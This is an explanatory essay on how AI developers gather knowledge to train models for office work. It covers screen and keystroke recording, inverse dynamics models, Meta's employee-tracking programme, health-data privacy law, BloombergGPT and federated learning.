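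He described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a task no longer needs judgement, for example by keeping people out of the area of a warehouse where robots move. They can also use machine learning, where a program infers the unstated rule from examples. Nobody can write down a complete rule for telling cats from dogs, but a model trained on labelled photographs can tell them apart.

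Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that AI can learn tacit knowledge only after somebody has put it into words. Its evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, such as job training. Measurable features, including a programme's length and the state of the economy, explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in results. Practitioners' know-how may account for some of the rest, but so may measurement error and features that nobody recorded. The claim about words is also too strong, since a model can learn to recognise cats from labelled photographs that don't explain what makes the animal a cat, and can learn chess from recorded moves without the players' reasons.

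Autor's second route requires examples that record what the expert was responding to as well as the response. Suppose one of the wholesaler's employees holds back a payment because a supplier's new contact sounded evasive on the telephone. If the ledger records only that the employee held the payment, a model can learn that employees sometimes hold payments but not when to hold one. With recordings of enough such calls, it might learn what evasive suppliers sound like, even if the employee could never describe it.

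### What the customer-support assistant learned

Customer support by text chat meets this requirement unusually well, because nearly everything that passes between the customer and the agent is in the chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore.

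Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. In the 2023 version of the study, which put the average at 14 per cent, novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more issues per hour. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

This pattern fits the idea that the assistant learned good agents' habits from past chats and passed them on, since novices had the most to learn. It also fits that less-skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents kept some of their gains when the assistant was out of service, so they had probably learned something from it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond describe their evidence that the assistant spread the best workers' practices as suggestive.

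Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Agents had little experience with these, but the assistant still had enough examples to learn from. For the rarest problems, the assistant also had few examples.

The study is good evidence for Autor's answer, but it covers only an AI assisting people in one kind of work. A person remained in charge of every chat and could correct a bad suggestion, so the productivity gain does not show how well the assistant would have done alone.

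### Young workers in codified and tacit jobs

If models learn most easily from what people have already written down, they should compete first with workers whose knowledge comes mainly from formal education. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using US payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect, then divided the ranking into five groups.

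Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, since separations fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others.

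The researchers then rated how much each occupation relies on codified knowledge, which people can teach from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge. They based the codified rating mainly on the education a job requires, and the tacit rating mainly on required experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely more on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge.

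The result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant after an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation, but the result for codified knowledge does not. However, required experience is a crude measure of tacit knowledge, because employers may also ask for experience to meet licensing rules or to reduce the number of applications.

Critics have proposed causes other than AI, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen discuss three. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to the 2022 rise in interest rates. Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before the release of ChatGPT.

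The table gives the payroll study's estimate of how far young workers' employment growth lagged in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Interest-rate exposure | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education halves the gap. That could mean something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or it could be an effect of AI, because graduates have the most codified knowledge. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from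 zero.

If the tacit knowledge explanation is right, firms that hire fewer juniors may eventually have fewer experts whose work can be recorded or who can write graders for later AI training, because junior jobs are where people learn what their seniors know. MacKenzie and Spinardi found something similar in American weapons laboratories, where the few dozen fully experienced designers were retiring.

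### Learning on the job

The methods so far collect knowledge first and then train a model on it. An apprentice starts with general ability and learns the rest while doing useful work. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that models cannot yet do this, citing developers' spending on training environments as evidence. A new employee does not need to practise on replicas of the office's software first. Patel reasons that if developers expected models to learn at work soon, they would have little reason to teach them skills such as using a spreadsheet beforehand. If developers do not expect this, he thinks AI that can do most jobs is further away than they suggest.

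The spending is weak evidence of what developers expect, because they may want a product they can sell this year, or they may think that practice on many programs teaches a model to learn new ones. But the limitation Patel describes is real. Using a model does not change its parameters, so the wholesaler's employees could correct how it treats freight in March and have to correct it again in April.

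A model can reread its history before each task, but only as much as it can read at once. If each of the wholesaler's 100 monthly exceptions involves about 2,000 tokens of emails and postings, a month takes up 200,000 tokens, and a model that can read a million tokens at once could hold five months. That is enough to learn that a haulier bills late, but by December the model would no longer have the spring invoices that the annual rebate partly relates to.

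Written memory takes less space. The model keeps notes, such as "this haulier bills a month late", and reads them before it starts. Staff can check and correct the notes. This works well for relational knowledge, but a note can state only what the model or its colleagues can put into words. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never played. The comparison slightly understates what notes can do, because they can also store past cases. A strong model might learn to spot suspicious invoices from ten saved examples without anyone stating a rule.

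Developers can also keep training a model after they deploy it, which changes its parameters and could capture knowledge that nobody can state. Such training needs practice tasks and a grader for each workplace. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply both without human data. The agent first explores a program and looks through documents collected from the web. One model writes tasks based on what the agent saw, and another judges the agent's attempts. After each round of reinforcement learning, the task-writing model makes mastered tasks harder and breaks failed ones into smaller steps.

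The researchers tested six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email program and specialist software for astronomy. Success rates rose by 3 to 29 percentage points, and training on one program did not ruin performance on others. The method also helped with software updates, a different operating system and a lower screen resolution, which had cut performance by as much as 51 per cent in relative terms.

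The automatic judge agreed with people 93 per cent of the time. If it errs at the same rate on good and bad attempts, about 40 per cent of the rewards would go to failures on a task that the agent gets right one time in ten. The agent improved anyway, and the gains are credible because the final tests used fixed rules instead of this judge.

The agent learned how software works by clicking around in copies that the researchers created and deleted in batches. Much of what a newcomer to the wholesaler has to learn concerns people, such as how patient the firm is with an old supplier, and a model could not learn this by exploring the menus. It can ask, as a human apprentice would, but if it needs help with all 100 exceptions every month, the two employees will save little time.

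## Recording how people do their work

The wholesaler could avoid interrupting its two employees by recording them as they work. Companies have three main ways to do this. Process mining uses the logs that business software already keeps. Screen recording adds what the employee saw, clicked and typed. Expert demonstration adds the employee's reasons.

### From an event log to a map

Most business software adds a line to a log whenever someone completes a step. For process mining, each line must record the case the step belongs to, the activity and the time. At the wholesaler each invoice is a case, and five lines of the log might look like this.

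| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Invoice received | Monday 09:00 |
| 4418 | Invoice received | Monday 09:05 |
| 4417 | Payment approved | Monday 09:20 |
| 4418 | Payment held | Monday 10:05 |
| 4418 | Payment approved | Thursday 10:05 |

The software sorts the lines by case and then by time, which gives a path for each invoice. Invoice 4417 was approved 20 minutes after receipt. Invoice 4418 was put on hold an hour after receipt and approved three days after that. The software then counts how often one activity directly follows another and draws a map with three boxes (received, held, approved) and three arrows. Each arrow is labeled with the number of invoices that took that route and their average wait.

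A map of a full year's 24,000 invoices would show how often staff hold payments, where work piles up, and which routes the staff manual leaves out. If two activities often occur in either order, the software can infer that the order doesn't matter. Making the map takes little work because the log already exists, and it helps a developer decide which kinds of case to record in detail or build environments for.

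However, a log has too little detail to teach a model the job, because it contains no screens or clicks and covers only steps taken in the logged software. The lines for invoice 4418 do not show that the supplier's bank details had changed, or that an employee phoned on Wednesday to check them.

### Screens, keystrokes and reasons

A screen recorder saves a video of the display and the time of every click, mouse movement and key press. Software lines up the two and cuts the recording into steps, each pairing a picture of the screen with the action the person took next. A model can then learn to predict the action from the picture.

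*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took six months to record 22,000 tasks in more than 200 applications and websites for AgentNet, a public dataset. The work cost just over $32,000, or about $1.45 a task. A million tasks at that price would cost about $1.5 million, which a large developer could easily afford, but a team working at the same pace would need 23 years to record them. The environment builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed usually charged over a hundred times as much per task, so $1.45 probably buys ordinary computer use and very little specialist judgement.

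In an expert demonstration, the person also says or writes why they take each step. For invoice 4418, the employee might say, "The bank details changed last week, so I'm going to ring them before we pay." A model could use that sentence to apply the rule to any supplier whose details change. It would need many held invoices to work out from the clicks alone which details on the screen mattered. However, speaking while working slows people down, and they can give only the reasons they can put into words.

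Some developers have a model write the reasons for people's actions afterwards. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 the screen before and after each action in a tutorial video, plus what the narrator said within a minute of the action, and asked for a short statement of intent. This suits steps whose purpose is visible, such as scrolling to find a button. It could go badly wrong with the wholesaler's telephone rebate. A model that saw an employee pay 2 per cent over the order price might write that the difference was too small to query. Another model trained on that explanation would learn to pay small overcharges.

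### Inferring actions from ordinary video

The internet has a huge number of software tutorial videos, but they don't come with a list of the clicks and key presses the user made. Developers can recover these actions with an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the screen before and after it. For example, if a menu opens under the cursor, the user probably clicked there.

OpenAI showed that this works at scale with the game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model to infer players' actions from video, and it identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy. They then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, kept 70,000 hours of clean footage, and had the model label every frame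 with the likely action. Finally, they trained a second model to imitate the players in the labelled video.

The inverse dynamics model has a much easier task than the imitating model. It can look at later frames as well as earlier ones, and it only has to learn how the game responds to the controls, while the imitating model has to predict what a person will decide to do next. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitator trained on the same recordings. As little as 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it, whereas recording 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

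Imitation also gave reinforcement learning a starting point. In Minecraft, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log, and a model that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. Reinforcement learning from scratch therefore earned almost no reward. The imitator first got some extra training on videos of early play. After reinforcement learning from that starting point, the model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. Human players given the same goal made one in 12 per cent.

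Later teams applied the method to office software. Lu and colleagues turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model before training it on human demonstrations. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, the computer-use test, was 15.8 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a model trained only on the demonstrations. Song and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model on about 600,000 screen changes that software produced by browsing live websites, so they needed no human labels. They converted 53,125 videos covering 69 applications into training data, which raised the scores of open models on OSWorld by up to 11 percentage points.

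Both gains came from models that were weak to begin with. Tutorials might add much less to models as strong as those Wang and colleagues trained in purpose-built environments, which scored above 60 per cent on OSWorld-Verified.

The inferred labels are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. Lu and colleagues' system detected 70 per cent of the actions in a test set, and when people checked 500 of its inferences on new videos, 66 per cent had the right details. Together these figures suggest that the training data correctly recorded fewer than half of the actions on screen. The system found only 8 per cent of single key presses, which often change little on the screen. A copy command, for example, changes nothing until the person pastes, perhaps minutes later. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an open model from a group called p(doom), processes ten screenshots at a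 time, about two seconds of video, which is too short to connect a copy with a paste minutes later.

Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, uses much longer windows. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports that the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings by contractors, roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. The company then used that model to label 11 million hours of screen video, and trained its FDM-1 model on part of the labeled video. In the company's own tests, models trained on the inferred labels were better at mouse control than models trained on the contractors' recordings, but worse at typing, which the company blames on errors in the labels.

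*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) uses the same idea to train the agent itself. The agent learns to infer the action from two screens and to predict the next screen from an action. It learns, for instance, that a particular click opens a list.

Standard Intelligence says that, because of its work, computer use is now limited by compute rather than data. That is plausible for skills such as finding the right menu, which people constantly demonstrate in public. But people make tutorials about popular programs and seldom film a day of routine claims handling. Of Song and colleagues' 53,125 videos, 16 per cent were about productivity software. A tutorial on a spreadsheet program would not cover the wholesaler's hauliers.

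### Small mistakes in long tasks

Another weakness of training a model to imitate recordings is that competent people rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose the wholesaler's employees never open the wrong supplier's account. If a model trained on their recordings does so by accident, it reaches a screen that appears in none of them. It may then post the invoice to that account, which leads to an even less familiar screen.

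Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 and showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a model makes a wrong move once in 1,000 steps while its screens resemble the recordings, and after its first wrong move gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first of *T* steps spoils all *T* of them, and a mistake at the last step spoils one. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

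0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = 0.001 × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

This slightly overstates the effect, because a model can go off course only once in each attempt. The table gives the exact values and compares them with a model that makes mistakes at the same rate but recovers immediately.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the model recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
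| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by ten if the model can recover and by about 90 if it can't.

This is the worst case, since office software usually has an undo button, and a model trained on a lot of general text may be able to back out of the wrong account even if no employee ever demonstrated it. Lu and colleagues' results offer a little evidence that small models do have this problem. When they raised the limit on each attempt from 20 steps to 50, the model trained only on demonstrations did no better, which they attribute partly to its inability to recover from early mistakes. The model also trained on tutorials improved by 1.65 percentage points, but that is only about six more of the test's 369 tasks.

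Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. The developer lets the model attempt the task, and an expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. The data then include cases where the model is in the wrong account and show how to get out of it. If the model can recover from its mistakes, its total error grows only in proportion to the task's length.

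Background recording cannot supply these corrections, because experts have to study the model's attempts, including the ones that went badly wrong. The wholesaler's employees would have to do that on top of processing their own invoices. Reinforcement learning is an alternative that also trains the model on its own mistakes, but it needs a grader. A third option is to deploy the agent under human supervision and save every correction the supervisor makes.

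### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta described a similar loop in April 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that agents would do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them. The agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time.

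The same week, Meta told its US employees that it was installing a recorder, the Model Capability Initiative, on their computers. It captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta explained in a memo that its models struggled with things like drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Logging keystrokes directly makes sense for fixing this, because Lu and colleagues could detect few key presses from video. Meta said it would use the data only to train models and would protect sensitive content.

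Employees asked how Meta would avoid collecting their health and financial information, since the recorder also covered Gmail. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth suggested they avoid checking personal email on work computers. When someone asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10 per cent of its workforce.

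Meta relaxed the programme in early June, letting employees pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and summarised in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). It still did not offer a general right to opt out (Quartz, 2026). More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme by then, and the number later passed 1,800. That is under 3 per cent of Meta's staff, although some who objected may not have wanted to sign during a round of layoffs.

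Later that month, an employee reported that anyone in the company could open data from the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites an internal notice that put the exposure at 45,000 data tables. Quartz reports that the material included private conversations and performance information and, by one employee's account, tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the most severe, and said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It paused the programme, after about two months of recording, while it investigated.

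The programme had not resumed by mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme restarted. Meta has not said whether it used any of the recordings to train a model.

Meta's Project OT gives no information about how well training on recordings works. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of the project, a plan to shrink many teams by as much as 60 per cent and give the work to AI agents. Meta's own data showed that the agents produced far more code but few more features. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called off planning for a second wave of cuts on 19 May, and Reuters could not establish why. The recorder was then only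 four weeks old. Meta had also introduced it to teach models basic computer use, whereas the agents fell short in turning code into finished features.

### Law, consent and incentives

Meta could impose its recorder in the United States because the law there allows it. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought European law would probably prohibit the programme. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity. Meta did not deploy the recorder in Europe. A developer that relies on such recordings would learn American ways of working first, which matters in fields such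 as tax and employment law, where the rules differ by country.

Consent also affects which work gets recorded. If employees pause the recorder for sensitive tasks, as Meta's June rules allowed, the data will contain little payroll, legal or personnel work. If taking part is voluntary, the people with the scarcest skills may be the least willing, because they have the most to lose from a model that can copy them. Staff who know they are being recorded may also follow the manual more closely and hide the shortcuts that make them good at the job. Zuckerberg defended the programme by arguing that recordings of skilled people improve models, but Meta's plan offered those people nothing for the extra value of their recordings.

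Paying people directly removes part of this conflict, and developers have done so in several ways. AgentNet's annotators and Standard Intelligence's contractors made new recordings. OpenAI was reported in January 2026 to be asking contractors for real work from their previous jobs, such as presentations and spreadsheets (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). It collected the files through a training-data company, Handshake AI, and told the contractors to remove confidential material first.

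Finished work can serve as the reference answer for a grading rubric, but unlike a recording, it doesn't show the steps that led to it. A model can practise the task only if the contractor also supplies the original request and source files. Removing confidential details can also remove what made the work instructive. For example, a spreadsheet of supplier payments without names or agreed discounts no longer explains why one supplier gets more than the order price. The contractor's former employer may also own the file, and it was not part of the agreement to supply it.

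### What happens off the screen

Even a complete recording, made with full consent, shows only the option the person chose. Before holding invoice 4418, the employee may have considered paying part of it or asking the director, and rejected both ideas within seconds. A model could learn from those rejected options how close the decision was. A developer can recover some of them by stopping the expert at selected steps and asking what else they considered, but experts will tolerate only so many interruptions.

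Conversations are harder to recover. The employee's call on Wednesday settled whether the new bank details were genuine, but a screen recording would show an idle accounting program for ten minutes and then, the next morning, a click on "approve". Recording phone calls would capture such conversations about future invoices, if the suppliers agreed, but would not recover old agreements such as the rebate.

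## Private, scattered and regulated data

Firms already hold years of records of finished work, and a developer that could use them might not have to record people doing the work. Some firms refuse to share their records. Others would share them, but the records are spread over systems that do not connect. In other cases the law restricts their use. People often call all three problems "a lack of data", but each needs a different remedy.

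A maker of industrial paint, for example, may have good reason not to sell its data. When a customer changes its steel, a chemist adjusts the paint recipe using a log of every batch that peeled or cracked. The log would be excellent training data, and the company could legally sell it. But a model trained on it could help rival paint makers, so the company keeps it private.

An insurer settling a claim for a burst pipe may have all the records it needs, but in four places. The policy is in one system, the customer's photographs are in an email inbox, the plumber's quote is on a contractors' website, and the last claim from the same address is in the archive of a company the insurer bought. An employee can log in to all four, but an AI agent needs a connection to each and some way to tell that "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane" and "14b Mill Ln" are the same home. According to CIO Dive, a survey of 1,050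 IT leaders for Salesforce, which sells software that connects applications, found that the average organisation has 957 applications and has connected only 27 per cent of them.

Emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. A model could learn from the records of patients who went home and had a heart attack within 30 days. Even if the hospital is willing to share those records and keeps them all in one system, privacy law limits who may use them and for what.

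More compute helps most with the insurer's problem, because a stronger model is better at matching addresses and writing the code that links two systems. A high enough price might change the paint maker's mind, but neither compute nor money would change the hospital's legal position.

Confidentiality rules can also make scattered data harder to use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Many had trouble with knowledge spread over separate documents and databases, and confidentiality rules limited which of those sources a model could read. One interviewee thought it unfair to compare agents with human developers, since "the agents do not have all the information".

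### What the rules permit

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. The rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets a hospital use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. Most other uses require a signed authorisation that states the purpose and an expiry date or event, and the patient can revoke it. An authorisation to sell the records must also state that the hospital will be paid.

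An AI supplier can handle patient records under a contract with the hospital. With narrow exceptions, that contract cannot allow the supplier to do anything the hospital itself may not do, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The supplier can therefore run a model that reads a patient's record to help treat that patient. Training a product for sale to others is more doubtful. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in the New York State Bar Association's health law journal, says this will not necessarily count as treatment, payment or operations. *Feeding the Machine* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, similarly warns that a supplier may combine several hospitals' records for those hospitals' own analyses and still have no right to use them for wider AI development.

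The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them for incompatible ones. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one and what could happen to the people concerned. Scientific research with proper safeguards counts as compatible. Health data also need a justification under Article 9, such as explicit consent. A French hospital can use a patient's record to treat that patient, but a company that wants to train a commercial product on it has to justify a new purpose.

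The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, creates a route for such uses. It entered into force in March 2025 and will apply from March 2027, with further parts applying from March 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Companies and researchers will request access from a national data access body, which can refuse. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists the training and testing of AI systems among the permitted purposes. Successful applicants will get the records in anonymised or pseudonymised form, with identities removed or replaced by codes. The regulation forbids some uses, such as advertising. Trade secrets may also limit which data are available, according to guidance from the EU-funded TEHDAS2 project.

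Trade secret law lets the owner decide whether to share the information. In the United States and the EU, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The paint maker could therefore show its log to a developer under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. But if the resulting model gave the recipes to anyone who asked, a court could award damages but could not make the recipes secret again.

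Lawyers have less freedom to share confidential information because it belongs to their clients. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type.

Many AI providers promise not to train their models on business customers' data. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents that organisations already use, describes a team that worked with medical records and relied on a contract barring the model provider from training on them. Such promises make firms more willing to let a model read their data, but a provider may then learn nothing from millions of business tasks.

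### Reading records and learning from them

Under these rules, a firm can often let a model read its records to do a task even when it could not, or would not, let a developer train on them. The model then uses the information for the firm's own work rather than for a product sold to others.

An agent doesn't need to be trained on private records if it can read them and they contain the answer. An agent handling an insurance claim, for example, can check whether the policy covers burst pipes, find the earlier claim and compare the plumber's quote with the photographs. *Measuring Agents in Production* examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. In its wider survey, 69 per cent of the agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams avoided training because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

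The gains can be large. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* describes a system at the drug company Novo Nordisk that writes clinical study reports from case details and expert-approved text. The system cut the time to produce a report from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Anthropic sells the model the system uses. The ten minutes presumably exclude expert review, which the company says now takes half as long.

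Finding answers in documents works less well when the information is spread over many sources. At one of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied, a standard search system could answer direct questions about well-organised documents but failed on complex questions that combined product requirements, regulations and code. A system that also stored the links between documents did better, but engineers had to define in advance what it should cover for each use.

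Decisions that depend on past outcomes are harder to automate. An agent can't look up in a document which chest-pain patients will have a heart attack after going home, because the pattern appears only across thousands of cases. With access to the hospital's database, it could count what happened to similar patients or fit a statistical formula to their records. This would be a form of learning from outcomes, even though the language model itself would not change. HIPAA may allow this analysis as part of the hospital's efforts to improve its own care.

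The number of cases then becomes the limit, as it was for the lender. If the hospital sends 5,000 chest-pain patients home each year and 0.5 per cent of them have a heart attack within 30 days, it sees only 25 such cases a year. Hospitals could collect enough cases much faster by combining their records, but they would need a legal way to share them.

### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg tested what a firm can gain by training a language model on its own archive. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat three open general models, the largest with 176 billion parameters, on four of five public finance tests. On Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, it averaged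 62 points, compared with 36 for the best of the other models.

Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the public tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). They compared its scores with those published for BloombergGPT and with those of much smaller models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. All scores are out of 100.

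| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this, though OpenAI has not published its size. General ability evidently mattered more than BloombergGPT's training set, which was half financial text, especially for the questions about company reports, which require multi-step arithmetic.

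The result is weak evidence about the value of private data, because little of BloombergGPT's training data was private. Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up 0.7 per cent of it, and web pages made up 42 per cent. BloombergGPT's largest lead over the other models was in predicting the text of company filings. These are public, but they usually come as PDF files, which other training sets tended to leave out. Much of Bloomberg's advantage therefore came from collecting and cleaning documents that a larger developer could also have collected.

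The public tests also included the text the model needed, so none of them depended on facts that only Bloomberg had. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tests, where private knowledge might have mattered more.

The small models are better evidence that task-specific data helps. The one that found names in financial agreements scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general text. These results are from 2023, and today's general models may well have overtaken the small ones.

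Training on an archive has another drawback in finance. BloombergGPT's financial documents ended in July 2022, so they didn't cover later events. *FinGPT* (2023) points out that such a model goes out of date quickly and is expensive to retrain. A general model that can search current news avoids the problem.

### Ways around the barriers

The simplest way for a developer to get access to a private archive is to pay for it. The paint maker could license its log for training, on the condition that the developer not sell the model to other paint makers. The developer would then lose most of its market, so the fee might have to be small, and the paint maker would have little reason to accept it.

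Partnerships with software companies avoid part of this conflict. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's work with the e-commerce company Shopify and the payment company Stripe. The terms are not public, but Barber and Denain think the software companies probably help to create environments or tasks. A software company can explain how its product behaves without handing over its customers' records, so this kind of partnership supplies expertise about the software but not the customers' know-how.

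A firm can also keep its data on its own systems and run the model there. In a survey by DataRobot (2026), which sells AI software, 64 per cent of respondents said they had to build and run agents on their own premises. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a company with its own programming languages and hardware that ran code-review agents on models it hosted itself. An interviewee there said the agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

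That gain seems to have come mostly from giving the agents access to internal documents. Adapting the models to the company's own languages was expensive and had limited success. The models were also less capable than the largest cloud models, and staff had to keep updating the document index as the code changed.

Federated learning trains one model on the records of many organisations without collecting them in one place. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns only the changed parameters, and the coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients:

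*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *w* is a parameter of the shared model, *w*₁ is its value after training at the first hospital, and *n*₁ is that hospital's number of patients. If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns 0.2 and one with 1,000 returns 0.6, the parameter's new value in the shared model is 0.3. The coordinator then sends out the updated model and the process repeats.

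Dayan and colleagues (2021, *Nature Medicine*) used this method at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients, the shared model scored 16 per cent higher on average than models trained at a single site. It also performed much better on patients from other hospitals.

That model was tiny compared with today's language models. To train a frontier model this way, a developer would have to give every hospital a copy of its most valuable product and find enough processors at each one. Federated learning also leaves some privacy risk, because changes in the model's parameters can reveal something about the records behind them. The hospitals also have to record the same things in the same way, so scattered and inconsistent data remain a problem.

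Properly de-identified patient records fall outside HIPAA, so a developer can train on them unless a contract or another law forbids it. Morgan Lewis describes the two methods of de-identification that HIPAA accepts. A hospital can delete 18 categories of identifier, provided it does not know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. Replacing names with codes is not enough by itself, because anyone with the key could reverse it.

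The deletions can remove information the model needs. The 18 categories include every date more precise than a year. If a patient went home on 3 March and came back with a heart attack on 9 March, both dates become "2026", and the model cannot tell that the visits were six days apart. An expert might let the hospital keep the interval. Rare combinations of illness, age and place are harder to keep because they are the most likely to identify someone, and they are also the least common in a model's training data.

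### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Some companies do not even let AI agents read their web pages. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, and it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports that a court barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026 and that an appeals court lifted the ban in August.

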